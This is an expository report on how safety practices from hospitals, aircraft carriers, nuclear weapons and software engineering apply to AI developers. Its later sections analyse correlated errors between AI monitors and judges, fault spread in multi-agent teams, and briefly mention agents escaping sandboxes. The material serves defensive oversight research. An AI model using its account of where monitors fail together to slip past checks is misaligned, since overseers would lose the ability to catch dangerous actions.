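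Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a doctor and nurse with intensive-care skills whom ward staff can call when a patient gets worse. The largest early trial took place in 23 Australian hospitals, 12 of which introduced a team. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reports that emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in those 12 hospitals, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and unexpected deaths was 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

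One reason may be that staff often did not call the team. The team had seen only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. The trial was also too small, because bad outcomes were rarer than its designers had expected and varied more between hospitals. The designers calculated afterwards that they would have needed over 100 hospitals.

Later evidence has not settled whether rescue teams reduce hospital deaths. *Failure To Rescue*, a review by the US health research agency AHRQ, concludes that the teams may greatly reduce deaths, but rates the evidence as weak. It found no eligible randomised trials among the recent American studies it searched. Four randomised trials from several countries, with about 455,000 patients in total, suggest little or no difference in hospital deaths, though with low certainty. The randomised evidence deserves more weight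 because a hospital that sets up a rescue team may be making other improvements at the same time.

A Dutch trial had much better results. After surgeons remove part of the pancreas, fluid can leak into the abdomen and lead to infection, organ failure and death. *Algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2022) tested a routine for catching these leaks early. All 17 Dutch hospitals that did the operation took part and switched to the routine in random order.

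From the third to the fourteenth day after surgery, staff entered each patient's temperature, pulse, blood results and other signs into a phone app. If a reading crossed a threshold, such as a temperature above 38.5°C, the app advised a scan, even if the patient seemed well. Depending on the scan, it might then advise antibiotics or an extra drain. The surgeon made the final decision.

Under the new routine, deaths within 90 days fell from 44 of 885 patients to 23 of 863, and organ failure fell from 10% of patients to 5%. Doctors recorded leaks in 28% of patients, compared with 21% before, a difference that could be due to chance or to the extra scans. The average cost per patient hardly changed. *Long-term oncological outcomes following algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Schouten, Prinsze and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 1,090 of the patients followed for a median of 56 months,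 those who had received the new routine survived longer.

The Dutch trial is the best evidence from hospitals that stopping escalation can save lives without preventing the initial failure. It tested the whole routine together, so it cannot show which part helped. But one notable difference from the Australian trial is that Dutch staff checked every patient every day and a number triggered the advice, whereas Australian ward staff had to decide to call for help. The Dutch staff entered data on 94% of the required days.

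The Dutch routine targeted a complication that surgeons knew well and whose warning signs researchers had studied for years. In engineering terms, it made hospitals more robust against an expected problem. The rescue teams had the harder job of responding to whatever went wrong. That is closer to what resilience engineers want, but the evidence that these teams work is much weaker.

### High-reliability organisations

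In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley looked for organisations that would be expected to have had disasters but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names the three they began with: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations.

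*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where jets take off and land in a small space among fuel, weapons and a young crew that changes constantly. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexible it was in practice. During busy operations, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. The ordinary chain of command returned during quiet periods.

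Perrow worried that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at the same time. The crew of an aircraft carrier can partly address this by alternating between the two, but that takes a great deal of practice, and the crew has to recognise when to switch.

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to reduce the findings to five habits. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* presents them as practices any business could adopt. Staff treat small errors as possible signs of a larger weakness, which Weick and Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. They are reluctant to simplify, so they distrust the first explanation that fits. They are sensitive to operations, so managers know what is happening on the deck or in the control room as well as what was planned. They are committed to resilience, and practise recovering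 from errors that get through. They also defer to expertise, as the carrier crews did.

Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate several of these with a story about the carrier *Carl Vinson*. A sailor realised he had lost a tool somewhere on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. He reported it, and the crew diverted the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day the crew held a ceremony to commend him.

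There is less evidence that these habits prevent disasters than their popularity suggests. Roberts admits that most studies start by choosing organisations that researchers already think are reliable. Studying only these organisations cannot show whether those with bad records have the same habits. She also repeats an old army story, probably invented, about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man's job had once been to hold the horses. Researchers who studied only that crew might have concluded that the gesture helped.

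The Berkeley group also studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the admired plant at Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. An AI developer could similarly have an excellent team running its training clusters and a careless one testing its agents.

### Refineries and nuclear weapons

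Frederick Wolf tested Perrow's theory more directly in *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (2001). He estimated the complexity of individual American refineries and compared it with their records of accidental chemical releases. The more complex refineries had more releases.

Wolf's study avoids the selection problem because it includes refineries with good and bad records. It supports the view that complexity makes accidents more common, and so supports the advice to simplify. It is weaker evidence for Perrow's explanation, since a complex refinery also has more pipes and valves that can leak in ordinary ways. It provides little evidence about escalation, because most releases were not disasters.

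The political scientist Scott Sagan made a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear weapons system because it looked highly reliable, so the optimists were most likely to be right there. Nobody had started a nuclear war by accident, and the military had strict discipline, ample money and several layers of safeguards.

Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for an intruder. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to planes armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

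Safeguards sometimes added to the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

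Sagan also found that the military often failed to learn from these events. Officers had careers and budgets to protect, so they explained near misses away or hid them from people who could have fixed the problem. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better than the optimists' did.

Sagan's evidence can also be read as an example of resilience, since the officer at Volk Field noticed the problem and improvised in time. But an organisation that depends on someone reaching the runway in time is a poor model for others. Sagan's most useful lesson may be that a poor system can have a clean record, so a researcher who selected organisations by their record alone would have included this one.

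### Reporting errors and stopping work

The carrier study and Sagan's archive both suggest that reporting is important. The sailor with the missing tool could safely admit a mistake, unlike many of the officers in Sagan's book.

Reporting without blame means people can describe an honest mistake without fear of punishment. American aviation has run such a scheme since the 1970s, and Barkett and colleagues suggest AI developers should have something similar. The protection can be limited to honest mistakes. A developer can protect an engineer who reports accidentally giving an agent too much access, and still dismiss one who sells the company's passwords.

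Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the results, then observed the units and found large differences in how openly staff talked about mistakes. The better-led teams were probably reporting errors that other teams hid. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden.

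Still, the possibility should worry any manager who judges safety by counting reports. Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports 15, while another makes 40 and reports eight. The second team makes twice as many errors but looks almost twice as safe by number of reports. If the manager rewards the second team, the first will learn to report fewer of its errors.

Reports are only useful if someone acts on them. Near-miss review means investigating an event that did no harm almost as seriously as one that did. For the bear at Duluth, the important question is why an intruder at one base could send armed planes towards the runway at another. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. People were overconfident in its design, so they discounted the early incidents and didn't ask such questions in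 time.

Stop authority is the most direct of these practices. Rochlin and colleagues reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck could halt flights without asking a superior, and had a duty to halt them if something looked dangerous. Superiors might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

That last condition is essential because a manager who punishes pauses that look like mistakes will probably lose the useful ones too. Suppose that pausing a training run costs a developer $100,000 and that one pause in 50 prevents a loss of $20 million. Fifty pauses cost $5 million, so the policy saves four times what it costs, even though 49 of the pauses will look like mistakes.

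None of these studies measured how many disasters each practice prevents. The case for the practices rests on observation, common sense and their low cost. Deference to expertise is perhaps the hardest to adopt, because an organisation has to know who the expert is before the emergency starts.

### Normalisation of deviance

Reporting and review can also fail when people get used to the problems they see. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster.

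Engineers first found erosion on the shuttle's O-rings in 1981, after its second flight. The design did not allow for any erosion, so they investigated. They worked out how much of the seal could erode before it failed, decided that the damage was within that margin, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights returned with more damage, they repeated the process. Each decision was reasonable given the last one, but over time the engineers came to treat a warning as routine.

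Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, contrary to the popular version, in which they knew the launch was dangerous and risked seven lives anyway. If she is right, adding rules may not help much, because people can drift into danger while obeying them. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

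Vaughan already knew the outcome of the case she studied. Engineers in every industry find small departures from the design and, after analysis, decide to accept them. Most of those decisions turn out well and don't become the subject of a book.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are now drifting in the same way. Besides the false reassurance of past success, they blame pressure to release products, which comes from competitors and from rivalry between the United States and China. They also blame what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps a problem from the people who could act on it, even though nobody deliberately hides it. A safety team, for example, may find a flaw and write it up but have no power over the release.

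The last cause is the loss of independent oversight, which Barkett and colleagues illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. Boeing had gradually given the software more power while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same kind of self-certification at AI developers, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

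The parallel is convincing as a description of incentives, and OpenAI did miss warning signs before its July 2026 accident. The parallel is weaker as evidence that drift is happening. Barkett and colleagues did not observe work inside an AI company. They point to public resignations by safety researchers and changes in companies' policies, but concede that these would also fit organisations learning from experience. They also acknowledge that AI developers think about such risks much more than NASA or Boeing did, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

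They propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. A company that is learning would change its safety policy when new safety information appears, while one that is drifting would loosen it in response to a competitor's actions. Researchers could check published policy revisions for these patterns. The results might be ambiguous, since a competitor's release can itself contain new safety information, but they would be better evidence than an analogy.

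Their recommendations follow from the NASA and Boeing cases. Safety staff should report to someone who is not responsible for the release date, and managers under pressure to release should not be able to overrule a decision to halt. Anyone who objects should get a written answer. A developer that releases a model in stages should require positive evidence of safety before each new stage, instead of going ahead unless someone proves that the model is dangerous. Kroll and colleagues add that companies should make room for curmudgeons, who criticise everything and whom a cheerful organisation tends to drive out.

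### How far the lessons transfer

Hospitals and carriers have stable procedures and long experience, which AI developers lack. Surgeons have removed parts of the pancreas for decades, so the Dutch researchers could use years of data to decide which temperature should trigger a scan. An AI developer replaces its models every few months. It may not know which signs come before serious trouble, and the signs that gave warning with one model may not do so with the next.

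High-reliability organisations also took a long time to become reliable. American air traffic control grew out of a 1926 law, and Roberts says all three organisations needed many years to reach the level of reliability the Berkeley group saw. Barkett and colleagues point out that none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old. The industry's youth also makes normalisation harder to spot, because there are few settled standards to depart from, and whatever companies happen to do becomes the standard.

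According to Roberts, a high-reliability organisation avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because it may not get another chance after the first error. AI developers, by contrast, learn mostly by trial and error. They train a model, find out what it does, and change the next one.

The carriers offer some encouragement, however. Their crews turn over so quickly that few sailors have long experience, and they train constantly to make up for it. A young company could copy the training, but it may first have to invent procedures worth teaching, which the Navy already has.

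Hospital methods should transfer best to the parts of AI development that most resemble surgery, where staff do similar work many times and can count the results. A developer could calculate its own failure-to-rescue rate for training runs or software releases by dividing the number of failures that became serious by the number of all failures. This rate would also depend on how many failures staff report, the effect that Edmondson found. If staff record 100 failures and 20 become serious, the rate is 20%. If they then start to report 60 previously ignored minor failures, it falls to 12.5%, even though 20 still become serious. The developer should therefore also track the number of serious failures.

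Developers will have no such record for new kinds of failure, such as an agent that finds an unexpected way out of its sandbox. Blame-free reporting and stop authority are probably the most useful practices for these failures, because a person can report or halt something strange without knowing what it will turn into. Fixed thresholds like those in the Dutch trial will take longer to establish, since the developer first has to find out which warning signs matter.

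## Experiments on redundancy and deliberate failure

Researchers can give an AI agent a corrupted file and watch what happens, but they can't infect surgical patients to see which wards notice. Experiments on software can therefore measure how much a second safeguard helps when the first one fails, which researchers cannot learn from hospital records.

### What a second safeguard adds

AI developers put several safeguards around an agent because no single one stops every accident. They might limit which files the agent can open, run a monitor that watches its commands, and ask an engineer to approve the risky ones. An accident gets through only if every safeguard fails to stop it, so extra safeguards help less when they tend to fail in the same cases.

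Suppose that two monitors each miss one dangerous event in 100. If the misses are independent, a miss by one monitor does not make a miss by the other any more likely, and both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 event in 10,000

Now suppose that both monitors read the same activity log, which sometimes leaves out a command, and that this accounts for a tenth of each monitor's misses. Each monitor then misses 0.001 of events because of the log and 0.009 for reasons of its own, so both miss

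0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 event in 925

This is common-cause failure, and even a small amount of it makes the pair almost eleven times worse. It also makes further monitors of the same kind nearly worthless:

| Number of monitors | Events that all of them miss, if misses are independent | Events that all of them miss, if a tenth of misses come from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
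| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The developer would do much better to repair the log, which causes more than nine in ten of the events that two monitors miss.

Redundancy has a better record in hardware than in software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this is because physical parts wear out independently, while design faults in software may not cause independent failures.

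A developer cannot easily prove by testing that two monitors fail independently. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous events would get past both, it would need about 30,000 dangerous test events with none missed by both. Looking for shared causes of failure, such as reliance on the same log, usually takes less work.

### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on this problem. It tested a method in which several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers were already using two-version systems on an Airbus aircraft and on Swedish railways.

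Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

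About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

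One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another is that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, two thoroughly tested safeguards could still share their worst flaws.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of them misdescribed it. The original conclusion was fairly modest. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and said that voting may help less than the theory of independence predicts, which means it could still help.

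Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, and the two can differ.

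Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of single-program failures, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting protects well against one bad program but cannot correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

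Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, taking the majority answer from five programs raised average reliability, by their measure, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, and rewording the instructions made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size the problem permits, which is a bad sign for safeguards because they matter most in unusual conditions.

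### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A model that monitors another has to judge rather than write code, so evidence from question answering is also relevant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On a set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

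Models from the same company agreed more often. Surprisingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. A developer that picks the two most accurate models as its monitors may therefore get two that miss similar problems.

More recent studies have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

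*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction that was not there.

When models agree on an answer, high confidence may not help to tell whether the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer, though the study compared them on only 46 questions and the amount of agreement could be due to chance.

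### Using one model to check another

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the situation that matters most for monitoring, in which two models both accept something false and nobody raises an alarm. They asked 15 models to judge true and false claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both accept is

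p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is zero, only the first term remains, which is the independent case. The result can never exceed the error rate of the better model. Two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims could therefore share anything from 0.5% of them, if their errors are independent, to 5%.

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, because these models were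 wrong often enough that many of their errors overlapped by chance. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

This advice may not hold for very accurate monitors. If two monitors each miss one event in 100 and ρ is 0.26, the formula predicts that both will miss about one event in 370, and correlation causes nearly all of these joint misses. Nobody knows whether monitors that accurate would be as correlated, but if they were, making them more independent would be worth much more than it was in this experiment.

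Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about a claim and its opposite. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more must be wrong once. If two models both do this, they share an error. But the method cannot detect shared errors when each model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, and a well-trained monitor rarely contradicts itself.

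Agreement between two models is weak evidence that an action is safe, because both may make the same mistake. Disagreement is more useful because at least one model must be wrong, and a person can investigate. Before relying on a pair of monitors, a developer should test them on events it already knows are dangerous and count how many both miss. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each combination of model and AI judge against true answers, because judges in their study gave weaker models too much credit for errors that the judges also made.

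It also helps to combine different kinds of safeguard. Two models may both overlook that a command will delete a shared folder, but the command will fail if the agent doesn't have permission to delete it. OpenAI called for independent controls after its July 2026 accident. Safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement may become more important, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

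### How redundancy can backfire

Extra safeguards can also create dangers, as the bomber at Thule did. Scott Sagan, who documented that case, developed the argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why more guards might make a plant less secure.

One risk of adding guards is that any of them could help an attacker from the inside. An AI developer faces a similar risk with a monitor that has the power to stop any agent. If the monitor has a fault, it could halt every healthy agent at once, including those handling an emergency.

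People also make less effort when they think someone else is checking. Suppose a careful engineer reviewing an agent's changes misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The developer adds a second reviewer, and both relax until each misses 32%. Even if their misses are independent, together they miss about 10% (0.32 × 0.32), so the developer pays twice as much for the same protection. If they also tend to miss the same things, they catch fewer dangerous changes than one careful engineer would.

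Sagan's last reason is that people who feel safer take bigger risks, the complacency problem that also worries critics of resilience.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a computer simulation of a guard force that supported two of Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can backfire. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not how large the effects are at a real plant. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepts that extra security can have bad side effects, including on guards' morale, and cites interviews suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American plants. But he points out that Sagan's argument shows only that plants need to think carefully about how many guards to have, not that more guards would bring no benefit.

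Bunn is right, and the same is true of monitors. A developer can reduce the risk of shirking by asking each reviewer to decide before seeing the other's verdict, and by making one named person responsible for the outcome. It should also count false alarms, because independent monitors are better at catching accidents but also give staff more alarms to ignore. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 harmless actions a day, and they flag different ones, staff will get 200 false alarms instead of 100.

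### How faults spread between agents

A team of agents offers another kind of redundancy, because each agent can check what it receives from the others. To test this, researchers put an error into one agent's work and compare the team's results with and without the error.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of faulty agents on six multi-agent systems, whose tasks included writing code and translating. When the agents worked in a line, each passing its results to the next, one faulty agent reduced performance by 23.7%. The loss was 10.5% when the agents talked to each other as equals, and 5.5% when one agent oversaw the others. Performance fell most on coding tasks, probably because one wrong line can break a whole program. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

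A much larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times, and in most runs they deliberately lost, delayed or damaged a message between two agents. In the runs with a fault, teams with a supervisor succeeded only 3.2% of the time, about the same as teams that worked in a line (3.3%). Teams with what the researchers called a flat structure succeeded 53.0% of the time.

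The difference comes from how the agents were connected, not from what the structures were called. In many of the older systems, the agent at the top saw several agents' answers to the same problem and could notice that one was odd. In the newer experiment, the supervisor received its evidence from a single worker, so it had nothing to compare a faulty message with. The flat team had an additional route that sent the worker's original evidence straight to the agent making the final decision.

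The spare route helped only with some faults. If a request was lost before the worker had produced any evidence, the flat team did no better than the others, because it had nothing to send by either route. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the final handover of evidence, where the flat team had its spare route, so the average of 53.0% makes the flat design look better than it would if faults could occur at any step.

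Many of the failures were hard to notice. A missing message usually caused an obvious problem, such as a delay. But when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. A developer that monitors only for crashes and delays would miss most failures of this kind.

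Better models did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that switching to the flat structure rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued less than 5%. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and Natella (2026) studied faults in the software tools that agents use, modelled on problems programmers had reported in public projects. These faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model six times as large kept no greater share of its score, and the software that ran the agents seemed to matter more than model size. They tested only two models from the same family, so a newer or much stronger model might do better.

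*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about common causes. The researchers gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents, and put errors into either the material all the agents shared or the material one agent received. Across six ways of organising a team, an error given to one agent reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the shared material reduced it by 16 to 27. In one team whose members all exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. The agents were fairly good at containing each other's mistakes, but had no way to correct a mistake they had all received.

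The position of the faulty agent also matters. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams are especially sensitive to errors in an agent that many others depend on.

A developer designing a team of agents can apply these results by asking, for each important piece of information, which agents would still have a correct copy if one message were wrong, and whether any of them would notice the error. If every agent works from the same summary, adding more agents will not help much, but giving one of them the original documents might.

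### Causing failures on purpose

Companies can run similar experiments on their own systems. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) traces the practice to Netflix, which in 2011 described a program called Chaos Monkey that deliberately switched off live servers to test whether its services would keep running. Engineers now call this chaos engineering and define it as controlled experimentation rather than simply breaking things.

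The experiment starts with a hypothesis. Suppose a team of agents writes a weekly security report. The engineers might predict that if a file arrives with a third of its rows missing, the checking agent will reject it within two minutes and none of its figures will reach the report. "The system should cope" would be a poor hypothesis, because almost any result could fit it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faults to try, each with an expected response. For instance, if an agent crashes, the coordinating agent should give its task to another. Some of these expectations look optimistic. If two agents agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote or an independent critic is supposed to catch the error, but the experiments on shared errors suggest that other models may well agree with the two agents.

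The engineers could then run a limited trial on a weekday morning, when staff are available, using copies of the files and a single team of agents. They should also run the same tasks without the fault, because some would have failed anyway. They need to check that the fault occurred in each run. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target, and counting those runs would have made the teams look slightly more or less resilient than they were.

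The engineers also need to set a stop condition before they begin. They might end the trial if a damaged file turns up outside the test area, or if another team's service slows by more than 5%. The automatic stop should not depend on the system under test, and the engineers should test it before they cause any failures. Some failures are too dangerous to cause. To test whether a sandbox holds, for example, a developer can use a harmless program that tries to get out, rather than a model that could do damage if it succeeded.

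A few successful trials are weak evidence that a check is reliable. If the checking agent rejects the bad file 20 times out of 20, it could still be missing up to about one in seven. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, the developer would need about 300 trials without a miss. This is feasible with agents, which can repeat a task overnight, but much less so with people.

Drills test the people. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, American nuclear plants used to face a mock attack about once every eight years. Participants shouted "Bang!" instead of firing real bullets, and the fight paused while referees decided who had shouted first. After September 2001, the regulator began requiring a mock attack about once every three years, and participants began to use laser guns that show immediately who shot first. Removing the pauses matters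 because they gave people time to think that they would not have in a real attack.

An AI developer could run an unannounced drill by alerting the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. to a simulated runaway agent. The developer would measure how long the engineer takes to notice the alert, decide what to do and stop the agent. The developer might also discover that the engineer lacks the password to cut off the agent's access, and could fix this before a real incident.

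Direct evidence that any of this improves recovery is hard to find. Much of the research that *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* describes is about how companies adopt the practice and which tools they use. A widely cited survey of practitioners comes from Gremlin, which sells such tools. Finding a weakness is useful if someone fixes it. But companies that test themselves this way probably have better engineers to begin with, so a good record would not prove that the tests caused it.

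Laboratory experiments offer some support. Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced faults to compare remedies. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an agent to inspect messages together recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost in the weaker designs. Yu and colleagues measured how errors travel between agents to decide which agent to repair. Disabling some agents' functions reduced accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent their method selected raised it to about 31%, almost the 32% of a team with nothing disabled.

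In both cases, however, the researchers created the faults themselves, so they tested recovery from problems they understood. To find out whether the practice helps with real failures, a developer could copy the Dutch hospitals and introduce it to its teams in random order, then compare how long their failures last and how many become serious.

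## Measurements of failures in large training runs

Large training runs have so many failures that recovery can be measured without causing any on purpose. The companies that run them expect these failures and publish figures on how well the runs recover, which makes pretraining the best-measured case of recovery in AI development.

### How often training stops

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7% to the GPUs. Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and software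 handled all but three of the stops without significant intervention by staff.

Newer reports allow a comparison. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, which keeps training runs going at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers a run spread over several data centres. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on clusters of two sizes at Meta.

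| Run | Chips | Average time between stops | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | under 30 minutes | 93.4% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes (estimate) | 44%, or 80% with a newer method |

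The ByteDance interval is based on 175 incidents, including stops to change the code. The 2.6-hour figure comes from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming each server holds eight chips.

The companies measured their own training runs, and not all of them measured the same thing. Google's 93.4% is the share of time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so only about 89% of the time went to new steps.

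Still, Meta clearly improved, since the 32,000-chip job used twice as many chips as Llama 3 and lost a smaller share of its time. Part of the gain came from prevention. By the same measure, Llama 3 had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Salpekar and colleagues say faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause but fell to 7.4% of interruptions after engineers fixed specific faults and aggressively removed malfunctioning chips. Memory faults are now the leading cause, at 22.9%. Newer chips may make prevention harder, since *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which one generation had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the previous one, possibly because it had more memory.

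### From alarm to restart

ByteRobust, a system for recovering from training failures, uses software on every machine to check the network, chips and operating system every few seconds. It can detect a crashed network card within 30 seconds, while the training program alone would wait about ten minutes before timing out. It also raises an alarm if the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, jumps fivefold or is no longer a valid number.

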